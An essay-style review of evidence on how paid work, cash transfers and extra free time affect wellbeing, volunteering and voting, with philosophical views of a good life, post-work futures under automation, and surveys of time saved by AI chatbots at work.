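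The survey also asked about Jahoda's five benefits. In Kasy and Lehner's estimates, the jobs clearly improved only social recognition, the measure of status. The gain in activity was borderline, and the gains in time structure, shared purpose and social contact were small enough to be due to chance. Kasy and Lehner nevertheless conclude that the jobs greatly improved all five.

The larger problem is that participants got a job and a 44% rise in income at the same time. Later results help a little to separate the two effects. Kasy and Lehner also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns. In 2021, participants with jobs had about €390 a month more than people in those towns, and scored 0.12 higher on an index of Jahoda's benefits and financial strain. By 2022, when both groups had started work, the income gap had shrunk to about €140 but the gap on the index was 0.13. If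 income explained most of the difference in scores, that gap should have shrunk too. This evidence is only suggestive, because about two-thirds of the people approached in the other towns did not answer.

Participants were employed for an average of 771 days over three and a half years, compared with 216 days for people in the comparison towns. The accepted version of *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026) puts the extra cost at €237 a month per participant and the gain in income at €102. In the 2025 draft, higher incomes fully matched the cost.

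A larger programme suggests that the gains do not extend to health. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2025) studies a scheme that gave people aged 50 and over up to two years of subsidised work. Two years after it ended, the scheme had raised the share of participants in ordinary jobs by 43 percentage points, but it had no measurable short-term effect on their health.

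### The same money with and without work

The refugee-camp experiment by Hussam and colleagues separates the effects of work from those of pay. Its participants were Rohingya refugees from Myanmar living in Bangladesh, where they cannot legally work. They spent about eight hours a day on leisure such as napping or sitting idle, and 78% had symptoms of depression.

The researchers randomly assigned 745 people, by neighbourhood, to three groups for eight weeks. One group got 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering surveys, and another got 450 taka ($5.30) for the same surveys. The third group got about 450 taka a week for work. On about three days a week, they walked around their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what their neighbours were doing. The four walks took about two and a half hours in total. The researchers told them that aid organisations would use the data to plan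 services.

Work improved an index of mental and social wellbeing by 0.21 standard-deviation units compared with the lowest-paid group. Cash alone improved it by 0.06, which could be due to chance, though the money could at least double what a refugee normally consumed in a week. Workers were 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed, and did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which are harder to exaggerate than answers about mood. But life satisfaction rose about as much with cash as with work.

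Afterwards the researchers offered another week of work at various wages, including no pay. According to the published abstract, 66% of workers would give up cash to keep working unpaid, though the detailed figures in the working paper imply 55%. Either share is high for a place where the typical person had no savings. Hope of a later job does not seem to explain the choice, since giving people a certificate of their work made no difference to their wellbeing, and former workers were no more likely to expect work later.

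It is less clear why the job helped. Workers and cash recipients spent the rest of their days similarly. People who were most idle at the start gained no more than others, and giving some workers a calendar of their working days had no effect. The strongest clue is that work raised people's sense of their value to their family by 0.17 SD more than cash did. Nearly all of this difference came from men, who felt more valued with a job and less valued with cash alone. Women felt more valued in both cases.

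The table compares the evidence on Jahoda's five benefits.

| Benefit | Unemployed Australians: linked to wellbeing? | Marienthal: change with a job (scale 0 to 1) | Refugee camp: did it explain the gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time structure | Yes | +0.05, may be chance | No effect from a work calendar |
| Social contact | No | +0.09, may be chance | Little sign of it |
| Shared purpose | Yes | +0.06, may be chance | Little sign of it |
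| Status | Yes | +0.14 | Yes, within the family |
| Activity | No | +0.11, borderline | Idlest people gained no more |

Status is the only explanation with support in all three tests. The tests give less support than one might expect to the popular idea that people without work suffer mainly from empty days. They are rough, though, and in particular a calendar adds little structure to a job that already has set days.

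### Can people have too much free time?

In *Having Too Little or Too Much Time*, Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield (2021) analysed two surveys covering 35,375 Americans and found that having very little or a great deal of free time was associated with lower wellbeing. In the diary data, wellbeing rose with free time up to about two hours a day, stayed level, and began to fall after about five. Sharif explained in The Washington Post (*Having too much or too little free time can be harmful*, 2021) that people with a great deal of free time feel they lack productivity and purpose.

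The surveys alone can't show that free time causes the fall. People with seven free hours a day are more likely to be unemployed, ill or living alone, and each of these could lower wellbeing. A diary also covers only one day, so some people recorded a lot of free time because it was a weekend.

The researchers therefore ran experiments that randomly assigned people to imagine having 15 minutes, three and a half hours or seven hours of free time a day for at least six months. People expected to be happiest with three and a half hours, and to feel stressed with 15 minutes and unproductive with seven hours. In another experiment, the disadvantage of seven hours disappeared when people imagined spending them on something productive, such as exercise or a hobby.

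These experiments show what leads people to predict unhappiness, not what makes them unhappy. In a recent American poll, 67% of people said that people need a job to have purpose and dignity, and someone who believes that will naturally expect seven free hours to turn out badly. Retirees' experience suggests that this prediction is too pessimistic, at least for older people. The finding that the idlest refugees gained no extra benefit also counts against it.

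The shorter-hours trials can't settle the question, because they moved people towards the middle of the range of free time. The Swedish public employees gained less than an hour of leisure on workdays. Some advice therefore goes further than the evidence, such as the UCLA Anderson Review's warning to busy people that entirely free days may leave them just as unhappy. To test that warning, researchers would have to give randomly chosen people several more free hours a day for months.

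### Choice, income and standing

Much of the gap between unemployed people and trial participants exists because most participants still had a job. Recipients in the German trial stayed in work, so they had the €1,200 on top of whatever their jobs gave them. Their gains are weak evidence of how they would have felt with the same money and no job.

Lost income explains part of the remaining harm, and more of it where the state provides less support. Plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Savings protected the Americans but made no difference in Europe, presumably because benefits already protected workers there. Within the United States, job loss has less effect on suicide in states with more generous unemployment benefits. But unemployment lowers life satisfaction by more than the lost income alone would.

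The best evidence on social standing comes from people who go from unemployment straight into retirement. Their income and daily routine hardly change, and they have no more choice about not working than before. Yet a German study found that their life satisfaction rose significantly, and a European one found that depression fell by 23% when people passed their country's early retirement age. The relief of no longer having to apply for jobs could contribute, but it is less likely to be the main reason, because excusing claimants from job applications in the Dutch welfare experiments had mostly small effects on their wellbeing. The main reason seems more likely to be that nobody expects retired people to work.

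The effect of choice is harder to isolate. Forced retirees and mothers without a job who want one do worse than people who got what they wanted, but no experiment has randomly assigned some people to choose and others to have the choice made for them. Choice also overlaps with the other two explanations, because people with savings can afford to choose, and people tend to think better of someone who left a job than of someone who lost one.

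If social standing matters this much, losing a job should hurt less when many other people have lost theirs. A British study found that it did for people whose partners, housemates or neighbours were also unemployed. But losing a job reduces life expectancy more where local unemployment is high. In Marienthal nearly everyone lost their work together, so few people can have felt singled out, yet villagers still withdrew from the library and clubs. Shared unemployment may remove some of the shame, but it did not replace the wages that villagers needed for food.

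## Volunteering, giving and civic life

The villagers of Marienthal left their clubs when they lost their jobs, but they had also lost their wages. The trials of cash and shorter hours are a better test of how free time affects civic life, because they gave people time or money without taking anything away. They offer some evidence on whether people who gain either one give more money outside their household, volunteer more or take a greater part in politics.

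### Giving money

Recipients in the German trial gave away about €155 a month, while the comparison group gave away €62. Bohmann and colleagues put the increase at 7% to 8% of the €1,200 payment. About €76 of the extra €92 went to family and friends, and €16 went to charity. When asked how the money had affected them, 63% of recipients mentioned donations or financial support for others, 38% mentioned leisure, and 37% mentioned work or education.

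OpenResearch, which ran the American trial of $1,000 a month, reports in its *Key Findings* (2024) on spending that recipients spent $22 a month more on supporting others than the comparison group did. This 26% increase was the largest of any kind of spending in percentage terms, but it was only about 2% of the extra money. The measure also includes loans and alimony, so not all of this money was a gift.

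Part of the difference between the countries may come from what counted as giving. The Germans lived alone at the start, so money for a parent or partner usually went to another household, while Americans often shared a home with the people they helped. OpenResearch's *The Financial Gift That Keeps on Giving* describes Mariana, who worked while her father was unemployed. She paid the family's outstanding bills and her father's car insurance, and bought the weekly groceries. A survey could easily have recorded much of that as spending on food and transport.

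Another American recipient, Zelda, had borrowed from her sister-in-law when her electricity was cut off. After the payments began, her sister-in-law and mother-in-law borrowed from her. Many recipients were pleased they could help, often for the first time in their lives, though the needs around them were sometimes overwhelming. Poorer recipients increased their support for others by $25 to $29 a month. The increase among better-off recipients was $10, which could be due to chance.

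All of these figures come from surveys, and people may exaggerate their generosity. The German recipients also knew that private donors had funded their payments, which could have made them feel that they should donate too. But most of the increase went to family and friends, whom they might well have helped with extra income from any source. Bank records would show how much the recipients gave and whether any of it went back to the charity that had paid them.

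### Volunteering

German recipients volunteered for 1.3 hours a week, 23 minutes more than the comparison group's 0.9 hours. The difference could be due entirely to chance, since the true effect could be anything from 8 minutes less to 53 minutes more. Recipients had also volunteered slightly more before the trial, and adjusting for this reduces the difference to 16 minutes.

According to participants' phone diaries in the American trial, recipients spent about as much time as the comparison group on community engagement and on caring for people other than their children. The differences were not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of activities they tested.

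Employees on a four-day week gained about five hours, so a change in volunteering should be more likely among them. In the British pilot, though, almost as many still wanted more time to volunteer as before, which suggests that few had started. The question didn't measure hours volunteered, so it can't show whether volunteering rose significantly.

Studies of laws that shortened working hours are even less informative. The French, Japanese and Korean studies found large increases in leisure, but that category is too broad to show whether anyone spent more time running a youth club or visiting an elderly neighbour.

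### How many people a trial would need

The German trial was too small to detect a modest rise in volunteering. Its margin of error implies that weekly volunteering had a standard deviation of about 2.6 hours, nearly three times the average. Most people probably do none and a few do a lot. For example, if one person in eight volunteered for seven and a half hours a week and the rest did none, the average and standard deviation would both be close to the German figures.

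A rule of thumb gives the number of people a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, if it has two groups of equal size:

people in each group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ gain)²

For a gain of 20 minutes, or a third of an hour, dividing 2.6 by a third gives 7.8. Squaring that gives about 61, and multiplying by 16 gives roughly 970. The table shows how quickly this number rises as the gain shrinks.

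| Gain in volunteering per week | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 110 |
| 20 minutes | about 970 |
| 5 minutes | about 15,600 |

The German trial had 107 recipients and a much larger comparison group. If the payments really added 20 minutes a week, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in four. Raising that chance to 80% with the same ratio between the groups would have required about 500 recipients, and the payments alone would have cost about €22 million.

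The American trial had 1,000 recipients and a comparison group of 2,000. With the same survey question and the same spread of answers as in Germany, it could have detected a gain of about 17 minutes. Its diaries covered only two days a month, so they could miss someone who volunteers every other Saturday. But each person filled in many diaries over three years, so a large average increase in volunteering is unlikely.

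Even 20 minutes of extra volunteering may be too much to expect. The German comparison group spent about 61 hours a week on the waking activities in the survey, 1.6% of it on volunteering. If people used freed time in the same proportions, the 1.3 hours freed in the cash trials would add about one minute of volunteering a week, and the five hours freed by a four-day week would add about five minutes. Almost no trial could detect changes this small, and they would matter little unless they came from a few people who had started to volunteer regularly.

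### Voting and politics

Richer Americans are more likely to vote than poorer ones. Political scientists often explain this with a resource model, in which people take part in politics more when they have more money, time and skills. The American trial could test whether more money increases participation.

*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* found that the payments had no effect on political participation or engagement. The researchers could rule out an effect as large as the usual link between income and turnout would predict. They checked registration and turnout in official records, so the result doesn't depend on self-reports. Trust in government, political polarisation and support for democracy did not change either. Finnish recipients, whose money came from the government, did report more trust in public institutions.

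The payments ran from late 2020 to late 2023, so the 2022 midterms were the only national elections held well after they began. Recipients also gained little free time on average, so the trial is better evidence about the effects of money than of time, and it cannot show what a whole free day would do.

According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on political attitudes, almost all recipients said in interviews that the payments had not changed their political participation. Many of those who had become more active gave other reasons. One woman had met a politically active friend while volunteering at a health clinic, and the friend's circle drew her into attending political events. People who avoided politics mostly said it was too hostile or they had lost faith in it. Some said they lacked the time or energy to learn more, and a few extra hours might help them.

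The Cherokee casino payments continued for much longer. *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (2020) found no effect on whether parents voted, but children from initially poorer families became more likely to vote as adults, which substantially narrowed the voting gap between them and children from richer families. The poorer families were those in the bottom half of incomes, according to Holbein's *This is the link between voting in elections and income*. An earlier version, *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, found no effect on parents at any initial income level. It also found that parents who voted tended to have children who voted, so without the payments more of the gap would probably have passed to the next generation.

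The researchers think people develop the skills and habits behind voting long before they are old enough to vote. That is plausible, since the payments also led the poorest children to get about an extra year of education. But only about 350 of the children in the study were Native American, and the effect on voting appeared only among the poorer ones. The casino's jobs might also have changed how these children grew up. If the finding is right, researchers would have to follow the children of people in cash trials for a decade or more to see the effect.

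### Who volunteers

American government surveys have generally found that employed people are more likely to volunteer than unemployed people, and part-time workers more likely than full-time workers. Retired people who volunteer tend to give more hours than younger volunteers. These comparisons seem to conflict on whether free time leads to volunteering, but the groups differ in much more than free time.

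Suppose that half of the population is well connected, and that 90% of these people have jobs and 40% volunteer. Among the other half, 70% have jobs and 10% volunteer. Suppose too that having a job has no effect on whether anyone volunteers. A survey would still find that 27% of workers volunteer, against 18% of people without a job, because workers are more likely to be well connected.

Cause can also run the other way, since volunteers can make contacts that lead to a job. Retired volunteers are healthier than many people their age, and some were already volunteering while they worked. Such comparisons can be misleading. Richer people vote more, but in the American trial, giving people more money did not raise turnout by nearly as much as that pattern suggests.

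The usual explanations of who volunteers have little to do with free time. Many volunteers start because somebody asked them, often a friend or someone already in the organisation. People who have colleagues or belong to a church, a union or a parents' group get asked more often. That could explain why the unemployed volunteer less than the employed despite having more time. Parents of school-age children are short of time but volunteer a lot, probably because schools and sports clubs keep asking them. Habit matters too, as people who have volunteered before are much more likely to do so again.

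If these explanations are right, a day off removes one obstacle to volunteering but doesn't give people a reason to start. This fits the British pilot, where few employees took up anything new, and the account of the woman whose friend introduced her to politics.

Alternatively, the trials may have been too small and too short to detect a change. They clearly couldn't detect small changes in volunteering, and six months may not be long enough for someone to join a group and become a regular helper. But they are less likely to have missed large changes. The German results make a gain of an hour a week unlikely, and the American results count against a large rise in turnout, at least over three years. So it is more likely that having more time doesn't by itself lead most people to volunteer more, though a shorter week might lead some to do so over many years.

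The French diaries could help test this, because people had lived with the 35-hour week for years by then. Researchers could separate volunteering from other leisure and compare employees on 35 hours with those on 39 or more. But the groups were fairly small, and many regular volunteers would have filled in their diaries on a day when they didn't volunteer, so only a large difference would show up.

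A better test would check whether people with a new day off would volunteer if someone asked them. If companies drew lots for an early start on the four-day week, local charities could write to a random half of the staff at every company, including those still working five days, and invite them to help with a particular task. About 700 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share who volunteer at least once a month, far fewer than researchers would need to detect a few extra minutes of volunteering a week. If the invitations worked much better among people with the day off, free time would matter, but only once somebody asked. If they worked equally well among staff on five days, lack of time would probably not be the main obstacle.

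## What the evidence says for rival ideas of a good life

People who gained a little free time hardly volunteered more. If a good life is a pleasant one, this need not matter as long as people enjoyed what they did instead, but it is more disappointing if helping others is part of living well.

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three kinds, following the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In his definitions, quoted in *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, the best life for a person is the happiest one, the one that best fulfils their desires, or the one richest in things that are good for people whether or not they want them. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed a fourth view, which starts from what people are really free to do.

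### Pleasure

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought that wellbeing was the balance of pleasure over pain, and that a pleasure's value depended on its intensity and duration. The enjoyment ratings that Ramey used allow a rough version of this calculation. Americans rated paid work at 7 out of 10 and television at 7.8, so moving five hours a week from work to television would raise a person's average enjoyment over 112 waking hours by less than 0.04 points. Even if the working hours they gave up were unusually bad, say 4 out of 10, the average would rise by only 0.17. So if the four-day week really improved mental health by about 0.36 SD, most of the gain probably came from something other than swapping one activity for another, such as being less tired the rest of the time.

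The evidence on money is more discouraging for a hedonist. Swedish lottery winners were more satisfied with their lives many years after winning but not clearly happier, and the American trial of $1,000 a month did not improve mental health on average. But the German gains in mood lasted at least 18 months after the payments ended, so better mood does not always fade.

Some studies find that unemployed people's average mood is no worse than other people's. If that is right, hedonism, the view that only pleasure counts, implies that losing a job does people little harm unless it shortens their lives. Many would take that as a reason to doubt hedonism.

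The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave a more famous reason to reject hedonism. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing it was unreal. He thought it would be a mistake to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not only feel as if we had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the hedonist's best reply, which is that people who value activities for their own sake become absorbed in them and enjoy them more. A hedonist can therefore explain this intuition without accepting that it is true.

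### Getting what one wants

Desire theories avoid Nozick's objection, since a person on the experience machine who wanted to write a novel has not written one. Economists like these theories because they can observe what people choose but not how much pleasure they feel. By this standard, leisure that people chose is good for them whether they spend it at a museum or in front of the television. Swedish lottery winners put just under a tenth of their prize towards working less, which suggests that they wanted other things more.

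But choices can be a poor guide to what people want. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to act to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that only attraction matters for wellbeing. Someone who accepts an extra shift because the manager expects it wants the shift only in the first sense. Such cases are common with working hours, since many employees in the American trial would have preferred more hours or fewer.

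People may also choose without knowing the alternatives. The encyclopedia describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood and chooses to remain one rather than become a cook or a gardener, because he has no idea what those lives are like. Some philosophers therefore count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. British employees were better informed about a four-day week after working one for six months, and 96% of them wanted to continue. But nearly half would have gone back to five days for no more than their usual daily rate, so for many the desire was fairly mild.

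People who know all their options may still want nothing impressive. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. A committed desire theorist accepts that this is the best life for her, and would say the same of a recipient who knows the alternatives and spends every free hour on video games.

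### Friendship, knowledge and achievement

Objective list theorists think some things are good for people even if they do not want them. Their lists often include friendship, knowledge and achievement. Some explain the list by human nature. Clark (2017) does so in *Good work*, where the good is the full development of human capacities over a lifetime of practice.

How good the trial results look depends on which goods on the list matter most. German recipients spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends but did not clearly spend more time on education or volunteering. British employees mostly did more of what they already enjoyed. The Irish artists reported spending many more hours on their art, which is the best sign of achievement in any of the trials, but they already had a craft before they received the money. The trials also measured hours better than quality. A time-use survey would record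 no change if someone read better books or grew closer to the same friends in the same number of hours.

Critics often call such lists elitist because they let a philosopher tell people who feel fine that their lives are going badly. One answer is a hybrid view, on which friendship or knowledge benefits people only if they enjoy or want it. On that view, enrolling reluctant employees in evening classes on their day off would do them no good unless they came to like the classes.

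Another answer is that judging how well someone's life is going does not give anyone the right to interfere with it. That would remove the tension in Altman's remarks about basic income, because he could care whether recipients created new things or played video games all day and still think that nobody should scold them for playing.

### Freedom to choose

Sen distinguishes what people actually do from what they are able to do, which he calls their capabilities. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities includes play, friendship and control over one's surroundings. The philosopher Philippe van Parijs, a leading advocate of basic income, makes a similar point with the phrase "real freedom". *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference* (Cholbi, 2018) explains that people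 have real freedom when nobody interferes with their choices and they have the resources to carry them out.

If capabilities are what matter, people can benefit even when a study finds no change. A German recipient who kept the same job and hours for three years could have saved enough to leave it, and so gained an option that would not appear in employment records.

Self-reported autonomy rose among German recipients, which gives this view some support. But British employees' sense of control over their schedules barely changed, and Kenyans on twelve-year payments felt slightly less in control of their lives than people in villages without payments. People's reports of how free they feel may also differ from how free they are, since someone who has never thought of leaving a bad job may not feel trapped in it. Researchers could measure this better by asking about specific options, such as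 whether people could live for six months without wages or take a month off to look after a parent, and checking the answers against their savings and contracts.

### What data can settle

None of these findings can show which theory is right. Suppose two researchers agree that a man spent his extra five hours watching television, that he enjoyed them, and that he learned nothing. They can still disagree about whether his life went better, and a larger sample would not settle the disagreement. According to the encyclopedia's entry on wellbeing, any theory, even one that uses empirical evidence, can rest only on reflective judgement. Choosing what to measure involves some of that judgement. For example, a trial whose main outcome is a depression score will tend to favour policies that a hedonist would like.

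Data can still refute the factual claims people use to defend a theory. Voltaire wrote in *Candide* that work saves us from boredom, vice and need, and many people expect that anyone who doesn't have to work will stop. Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, replies that people in basic income experiments did not become idle but invested in themselves and their families. The evidence supports his first claim better than his second, since most recipients and lottery winners kept working but few clearly used the time to improve themselves.

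The opposite claim, that free time alone brings purpose, is no better supported. The Rohingya refugees had plenty of leisure, and most had symptoms of depression. They had many other reasons to be depressed, but paid work helped them more than the same amount of money without work.

### Is paid work a good source of meaning?

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog name four things people get from work besides wages: excellence, contributing to society, community and recognition. A job can supply some without the others. A gravedigger, for example, may know the work is useful but have no company and get no thanks. They call work a "privileged context" for these goods, partly because it takes up so much time. Becoming excellent at something takes years, and people with a job and children have few hours outside work to do so.

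Danaher, an Irish legal scholar and philosopher, thinks people would do better without paid work. Danaher accepts that many people like their jobs and doesn't dismiss them as deluded, but argues that a choice that makes sense for each person produces a bad labour market for most people when everyone makes it. Jobs are insecure, pay is unequal, employers have arbitrary power over their staff, and people spend much of their remaining time making sure they stay employable. The fact that some workers are happy therefore doesn't disprove the argument.

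In *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), the economist Daniel Susskind argues that the link between work and meaning is not a necessary one. People may find meaning in work mainly because that is where they spend their time, and might find it in other activities if they spent their time on those instead.

If lack of time keeps people from finding community, contribution and excellence outside work, those who gain time should find more of all three. The trials support this for community, since German recipients saw more of their friends, but not for contribution, since volunteering hardly changed. A few extra hours a week over six months is probably too little to tell whether it holds for excellence.

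Cholbi, a philosopher, argues more boldly that policymakers should give less weight to people's desire to work because it is an adaptive preference. The idea comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox is sensible to give up, but he has no evidence about how the grapes taste. Similarly, women whom a sexist society bars from university may come not to want to go, and most people would not accept this as a reason to keep them out. Cholbi thinks our desire to work comes from living under unjust conditions, in societies where life without a job is hardly thinkable.

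Many desires formed under unjust conditions are reasonable, so Cholbi needs a sign that the conditions are responsible for a desire. Cholbi proposes a mismatch between people's overall view of work and their view of its parts. In a 2008 survey, fewer than half of American workers were "very satisfied" with any one of six features of their jobs, yet 51% were satisfied with their jobs overall.

This is weak evidence, because the two figures use different standards. Someone who is fairly satisfied with all six features could be satisfied overall without contradiction. The six features (hours, training, health benefits, pensions, retirement age and pay) also leave out nearly everything on Gheaus and Herzog's list. A nurse who dislikes the pay and the hours but loves caring for patients can consistently be satisfied with the job overall.

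Preferences can also adapt to having no work. The researchers in Marienthal classed many unemployed families as "resigned" because they had cut their wants to what they could afford and felt fairly content. Few people would conclude that these families needed nothing more. Cholbi's advice to shorten the working week and lower retirement ages, so that people can see the alternatives, suggests a better test. If people want work only because they can't imagine anything else, French employees who have worked 35 hours a week for years should want to cut their hours further than similar employees on 39 do.

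### A world with no jobs at all

Danaher argues that machines good enough to do every job would probably also be better than people at science and at relieving suffering, so they would take over many of the activities that people might have turned to instead of work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he considers merging humans with machines to keep up, but prefers a life centred on games, along with friends and family.

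The philosopher Bernard Suits defined a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Danaher adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that winning it serves no larger purpose. Many activities would count. Nobody needs a blacksmith to make a sword by hand any more, so a person who does it for love is already playing something like a game. Danaher argues that this kind of skilled dedication is one of the best things in human life, and that the need to earn money tends to spoil it.

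The obvious objection is that life would be less worthwhile if machines did everything important. Danaher replies that we might have a duty to accept such a life. If self-driving cars were much safer than human drivers, insisting on driving yourself would be wrong, and the same could become true of medicine. Danaher also points out that the skills and friendships people develop through games are real.

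That reply leaves out the wish to be useful. *Good Work* argues that many people want to spend some of their time doing good for others, and that caring about this makes work a good part of life. Games that serve no purpose cannot satisfy that wish. The refugee-camp experiment suggests that the wish is strong, at least among men, who felt more valued by their families when they had a job and less valued when they received the money without a job. Danaher could plausibly answer that people would still matter to their friends and children, since a machine may cook a better dinner than your brother but can't replace a visit from him.

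Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* considers a more extreme world, where human effort has no practical use. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom treats the loss of jobs, which he calls shallow redundancy, as the easier problem. The remedy is a culture that teaches people to enjoy hobbies, art, nature and conversation. Deep redundancy is worse because even self-improvement becomes pointless. Tiny robots could keep you fit while you slept, and an AI system could edit a new language into your brain.

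Bostrom is still optimistic. Life could be full of intense beauty and pleasure, and AI could set people absorbing challenges, which Bostrom calls "artificial purpose". People could also find meaning in loving what is good without having to produce it. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh these gains against the lost meaning, so readers can't judge whether the gains outweigh the loss.

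We can learn almost nothing about deep redundancy from the trials, because participants always had useful things to do. They are somewhat more informative about a culture of leisure. The British evidence that few people took up new activities on their own suggests Bostrom is right that people would need to be taught.

In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) considers the period before this, when many people have lost their jobs and most others still have one. Scripter grants that people could in principle find meaning outside work. But a person's sense of what matters builds up over decades, and a 50-year-old printer who loses the trade can't replace it by choosing from a list of worthwhile hobbies. If Susskind is right that meaning depends on the society people live in, losing a job is especially damaging in a society organised around jobs.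 The evidence on unemployment supports Scripter here.

### From one free day to five

Most of the trials freed between one and five hours a week, while a life without work would free about 40. If the first hours freed are the most valuable, scaling up the trial results would overstate the benefit of freeing all 40. The table shows a made-up example in which a worker gives up the least rewarding working day first and enjoys each extra free day a little less than the last.

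| Free day | Value of the working day given up | Value of the free day | Gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | +4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | +2 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The total gain from five free days in this example is zero, but a trial of one free day would show a gain of 4, and multiplying that by five would wrongly predict 20. With other numbers the total could be well above zero, and each extra day might even add more than the last. For example, someone who would play the cello badly for years with one free day may get good enough to join a quartet with five.

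The company trials can't settle which is closer to the truth. Employees who cut eight or more hours reduced their burnout by 0.27 points more than the reference group, or at most 0.034 points an hour. If cutting all 39 hours of a workweek reduced burnout at that rate, the average score would fall from 2.83 to about 1.5 on a scale that starts at 1. That extrapolation isn't credible, because burnout is mostly about the strain of a job, and a person without a job could have a very low burnout score and still be miserable.

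Some benefits of work may also depend more on having a job than on its hours. An employee who works four days a week still has a job title, colleagues and a regular place to go. Of the benefits Jahoda listed, status has the strongest support in the evidence on unemployment, and a person who goes from four days to none could lose that status all at once.

But status depends on what other people do. Scripter reports Bostrom's argument that the harms of joblessness may not apply in a world where nobody has had a job for a long time. This fits the relief that unemployed people feel when they reach retirement, though retired people have usually worked for decades and may feel they earned their rest. Danaher admits that people without jobs would still compete for fame and status, perhaps through their games, so some people would still lose out in a world without work.

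Adaptation makes the prediction even harder. The effect of the German payments on satisfaction with income halved within three years, while the gain in Swedish lottery winners' life satisfaction had not faded after more than ten years. People might get used to endless free time, or they might slowly get better at using it. Few trials have lasted long enough to show either.

Everyone in the trials also grew up expecting to work. Susskind suggests that children who never expected to need a job might choose different friends, skills and ambitions. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Scripter quotes, replied to Susskind that it would be "imprudent to presume" that most people alive today could adapt seamlessly. Both could be right, since they are talking about different generations.

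To get closer to a life without work than past studies have, researchers could offer every adult in ten villages of about 100 adults $30,000 a year for ten years, and compare them with ten similar villages that got nothing. The payments would cost $300 million, less than the $481 million that 122 American pilots have handed out. People could still take jobs, so the trial would show how many wanted one or two free days a week, how many wanted all five, and whether that changed as their neighbours stopped working. It would not show what people would want if they had grown up in a world without jobs.

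## What AI does with people's time, and what good it should serve

Danaher and Bostrom imagine machines taking over nearly all work. So far, AI tools have mostly saved people time within their jobs, and employees have spent most of that time on other tasks.

### Where the saved hours go

The best evidence comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, and linked their answers to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working hours on average, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week.

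That figure is a rough estimate based on how often people said they used a chatbot and how much time they said it saved them on those days. Answers of more than an hour a day counted as 90 minutes. Ninety minutes is 19% of an eight-hour day for a daily user, but about 4% of the working week for someone who used a chatbot one day a week.

The table shows what people who saved time did with it. They could give more than one answer.

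| Occupation | Hours saved by users | Did other tasks | Did more of the same task | Took more leisure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 6.1% | 86% | 34% | 8% |
| Software development | 5.6% | 84% | 37% | 8% |
| Law | 2.6% | 85% | 31% | 6% |
| Office clerks | 2.2% | 86% | 29% | 5% |
| Teaching | 0.7% | 85% | 15% | 4% |
| All 11 occupations | 3.0% | 85% | 29% | 6% |

Marketing staff saved almost nine times as large a share of their working time as teachers did, but were only about twice as likely to use any of it for leisure. Another 7% of those who saved time took longer breaks.

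Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot use had no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and they could rule out an average change of more than 2%. So users can't, on average, have taken the whole 3% time saving as shorter hours, but they could have taken a little of it without a detectable change in the records. If 6% of users had taken their whole saving as time off, average hours would have fallen by only about 0.2%.

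Chatbots also created work. Even where employers did nothing to promote them, 8% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, and about 35% of the new AI-related work was checking the AI's output or whether its use was ethical and legal. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten still had extra work, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, reached a different conclusion using a 2025 survey of 5,512 Korean workers. People who had used AI at work in the previous week saved 3.8% of their working time, but those who saved more time did not produce more. Suh and Oh concluded that workers had mainly used the saved time as leisure on the job.

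That conclusion is probably too strong. The share of work time that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. The time saved could be up to an hour and a half, so leisure accounts for perhaps a third of it. People also estimated their time savings and output from memory, and errors in either would hide a real link between them. Still, the Danish survey may understate leisure at work, because people may be reluctant to admit it when asked directly.

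Koreans who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output had not changed. The link was modest. Saving 10% of working time went with a gain of 0.4 points in satisfaction on a scale from −5 to 5.

### The newest American figures

AI systems have improved a lot since the Danish survey, and more recent surveys show larger savings for some people. For *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed American adults, including 20,275 workers, between June and August 2026. A third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, and 9% said it saved them eight hours or more. That 9% accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

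About one American worker in eleven may therefore already save more than the five hours that a typical company trial of the four-day week freed. These workers are mostly well educated and well paid. Among people with a graduate degree, 59% saved at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of those who had only finished high school. The sample came from online panels, whose members may use AI more than other people do.

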